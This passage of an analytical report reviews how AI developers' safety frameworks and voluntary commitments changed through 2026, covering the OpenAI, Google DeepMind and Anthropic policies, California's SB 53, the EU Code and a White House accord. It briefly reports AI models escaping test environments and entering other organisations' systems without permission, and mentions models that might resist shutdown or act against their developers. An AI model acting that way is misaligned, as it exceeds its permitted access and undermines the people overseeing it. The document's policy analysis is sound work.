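*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI forum, identifies the same weakness. It argues that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The post also praises the new version for its clearer structure and for covering the risk that a model acts inside the company against its developer's wishes. The first version had a single sentence on alignment, which the post calls "extremely frustrating".

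OpenAI also added a clause that lets it reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities and weaker safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are substantial, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

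OpenAI also changed how it classifies models that could help people make biological weapons. A model that helps people with a basic technical background make a known weapon still counts as "High" and needs safeguards before release. But the definition of "Critical" no longer includes helping "anyone" do so. It now covers models that can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process without human intervention. Helping amateurs make a known weapon therefore no longer triggers a halt in development, however little skill they need.

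The halt still applies to other dangers. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI has to stop development until it has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

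On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first "Critical" model. Its announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to implement this proposal.

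### Google DeepMind's later versions

Google DeepMind's second version, from February 2025, filled part of the gap in the first by recommending a level of security for each CCL. Under this version, the company's adoption of the measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The third version, from September 2025, added a CCL for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. It also expanded the coverage of models that might resist human attempts to direct them or shut them down, and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

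### What became of Anthropic's undertaking to pause

Anthropic loosened its policy in stages. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records every revision. In October 2024, the company dropped the sixfold buffer, which it said the science of testing could not yet support, and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six to allow more thorough work. It also stopped treating early signs of self-replication as a reason to apply ASL-3 safeguards, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first described were dangerous enough to require them. Those signs would now lead to more testing and faster preparation.

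Anthropic kept its commitment to pause through these changes, but in a weaker form. In May 2025, it still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But if it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could use other measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the latter include many of its strictest safeguards. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally," it wrote. It argued that the danger to society depends on all developers, and that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research. In a statement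 to Business Insider, which Firstpost quoted, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when ARC Evals allowed for such a case in its outline and Anthropic chose a much narrower exception. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before the promise had caused that harm. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless.

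Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
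- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

These promises resemble Beth Barnes's early idea of rivals agreeing on precautions. But they depend on Anthropic knowing things about its competitors that it admits it often won't know. The most worrying case falls between the two, when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor. In that case, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

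In the biological weapon example, the current policy commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, such as access controls and filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic expects these protections to meet its recommended standard but does not guarantee that they will. It no longer promises to stop training if they fall short.

In exchange, Anthropic has taken on new reporting duties. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report in which it states whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the risk anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve it. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and omits important information from the public version. Anthropic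 also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments".

The threshold for automated research became important within months. A model could cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic could also declare the threshold met if it saw or expected a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused by automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold.

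Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The declaration alone does not require a delay, since Anthropic would also need the evidence about its competitors.

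On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its first policy might have required a delay for much the same reason, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presented the latest steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considered pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable".

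## Have the companies kept these promises, and what has replaced them?

The companies have kept some of their promises, but outsiders can check only part of the record. They can see whether a company has published a model report or a framework, but very few can see how well it guards its model weights. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish frameworks, and the EU has built frameworks into its own rules. The White House has again relied on voluntary promises, in an accord that six companies signed in September 2026.

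### How the White House commitments scored

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues published the fullest assessment of the White House commitments. They graded all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what each company had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 results, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53.3%.

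The companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which doesn't match the individual companies' scores.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three available points each.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its weights well and still score zero by disclosing nothing. Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy about defences is sensible, but point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. They also think the promise suited some signatories badly, because those companies mostly do not develop their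 own models.

The scores can also overstate a company's compliance. Watermarking had the highest average, 92.2%, but half the signatories received full marks despite making no models that produce sound or images. The other eight averaged 83.9%. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even where a company's other behaviour contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned a point for working with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

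Some of the low scores are harder to justify by a need for secrecy. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding people who report weaknesses, and such a scheme is of little use if people don't know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every risk the White House listed. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

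None of the 30 indicators gives a point for publishing a framework, but a company could still earn points indirectly because the researchers searched the frameworks for evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the first three companies to publish frameworks, took the top three places. Microsoft came fourth with 73.3%, although it did not publish a framework until February 2025, after the study's cut-off date.

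The scores also do not show that the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the September 2023 group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect this gap reflects how well the commitments already matched the first group's business practices. They recommend that companies report, six months after making such promises, what they have done about each one. An earlier review by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had similar limits. For the first anniversary of the commitments, she asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but much less on information sharing and public reporting.

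### How the frameworks scored

The main Seoul commitment is easier to check because it required each company to publish a framework. Twenty companies eventually signed, with a deadline of February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, which leaves eight signatories without one, among them Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Some of the twelve were late. xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

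In December 2025, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

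That last finding seems to conflict with METR, which found conditions for halting development in eight of the frameworks. This is probably because METR counted any such condition, while SaferAI wanted a precise one. A promise to stop if safeguards are inadequate would meet METR's standard but not SaferAI's.

OpenAI's 83.3% on the White House commitments is not comparable with SaferAI's figures, because Wang and colleagues applied a low standard, asking whether companies had shown some evidence of doing what they promised, while SaferAI compared the promises themselves with good practice elsewhere. Both groups worked from documents, so neither could establish whether a company's staff follow its framework when a release is at stake.

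### The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to users of its free app within days. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety and that it would publish the model card when the model became generally available. It published the card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. Critics complained that the card was thin and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

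In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined the model.

The accusation is stronger under the White House commitments than under the Seoul ones. The sixth White House commitment calls for a report on every significant public release within scope, and makes no exception for experimental models. Google had promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model, and it immediately topped a popular leaderboard, so it was probably within scope on either reading of "current industry frontier". Anyone could use it free of charge, so it is also hard to deny that the release was public. Google's best defence is that the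 commitment sets no deadline and that it did eventually publish a card. But the card came three weeks after the release, too late to help people who had to decide before then whether to trust the model.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to be open about how they assess and manage severe risks, but neither the commitments nor Google's framework required a report on the day of each release. The parliamentarians had a fair complaint about the spirit of the promise, but they could not point to a clear breach of its wording.

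### From promises to law

A month before the Gemini card appeared, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed the change. Anthropic had not withdrawn from the commitments. It said it remained committed to them and would add a section to its site showing how its work matched them. It was still listing them that August.

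By then, legislators were turning parts of the voluntary system into law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things:

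- how it sets and checks thresholds for catastrophic risk;
- how it reduces those risks and uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased model weights;
- how it manages the dangers of using its models internally.

The developer must then follow its framework, review it every year and publish any significant change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Google's three-week delay would probably break this rule today. However, the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a company might try to claim this exemption for an "experimental" release. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

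SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves. It does not set any capability thresholds or require a company to stop when it reaches one. The penalty is a large improvement on 2023, when the closest thing to enforcement was a possible case for deceptive business practices. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate than an exact one.

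The EU goes further on when companies should stop. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to do so. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework with defined tiers of risk, to send regulators a report on each model before release and to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company still makes that judgement, but regulators can question it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

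These laws probably don't end the White House commitments, at least on subjects that no American law covers. The companies meant to keep the commitments only until rules on "substantially the same issues" took effect. SB 53 overlaps with them on weight security and public reports, and partly on testing, but it doesn't cover watermarks, rewards for finding weaknesses, bias, or research into cancer and climate change. The EU's rules cover more, including labels for AI-generated content, but it would be odd for a promise to an American president to lapse because of a European law.

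### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Four of the companies had made the original commitments in July 2023, and Nvidia had joined two months later. Amazon and Microsoft, both original signatories, did not sign the accord.

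Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. The 2023 commitments had asked companies to examine how models interact with other systems, but not to prevent such accidents during testing.

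Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
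2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The quoted passages mention neither the 2023 commitments nor the frameworks.

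The outside auditor is the most important addition. When the first seven companies signed in 2023, Fortune (2023) noted that some of their promises called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The accord at least clearly requires an audit, and it covers training as well as release. It is narrower in other ways, since the quoted terms include no watermarks, public model reports, capability thresholds or promise to halt.

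The auditor's task is also limited. It checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are meant to do, so a weak control that works as designed could pass. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, compared the process to the financial controls of large corporations, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). Financial auditors, however, work to accounting standards that the audited company did not write. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

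The companies' frameworks could supply part of the missing standard. For example, an auditor could check whether OpenAI had tested for the capabilities named in its Preparedness Framework and applied the safeguards that the results required. The quoted terms do not call for such checks.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX representing xAI, and they agreed on some. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Those standards may answer some of Wheeler's objection, depending on who writes them and how strict they are. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a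 company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "all self-regulating". He was considering a committee of about ten people to monitor the industry, but IANS found no settled membership or powers for it.

### Do voluntary promises delay regulation or prepare it?

The dispute began when the commitments were announced. In its response, the campaign group Accountable Tech said companies should have to prove their products safe before deploying them, and urged the Biden administration to keep up the pressure. In October 2023, Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, made a related criticism of the frameworks, arguing that responsible scaling policies lacked basic elements of risk management and gave a misleading impression of safety. If he was right, politicians might accept these policies in place of something better.

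ARC Evals clarified that same month that it did not want such policies to replace regulation. Paul Christiano, who had helped design them, thought it unlikely that every company would adopt an adequate policy or accept enough oversight without being forced. But he also thought early adoption made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had serious reservations if he had believed it made regulation less likely. At the Bletchley summit a few days later, Dario Amodei called Anthropic's policy a "prototype" for regulation. He did not want governments to copy it into law word for word, but thought companies could find out which rules worked before legislators made them compulsory.

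SB 53 and the EU Code are good evidence for Amodei's view. Both base a legal duty on the safety framework, a document that companies had been writing for about two years. A law is much easier to pass when the companies it regulates can't plausibly call it unworkable. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did.

But companies can also use one set of promises to avoid another set of rules. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with the federal government. The proposal would have let a voluntary agreement substitute for compliance with state law, but California did not adopt it in that form.

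At the federal level, the critics have the stronger case so far. In 2023, the White House presented voluntary commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, but three years later it obtained more voluntary commitments. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws", but doesn't commit anyone to try. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

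Supporters of self-regulation see less of a problem. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard, though one that leaves questions open. An industry standard can lead to law only if outsiders can see how it works, and the administration has not always allowed this. Three weeks before the accord, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the terms of a separate voluntary scheme under which the government reviews frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

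The voluntary promises are probably not the only reason there is no federal law. Congress had passed no general AI law before July 2023 either, and Trump has resisted new safety rules for other reasons, chiefly the race for AI dominance. But the promises have given each administration something to announce in the meantime.
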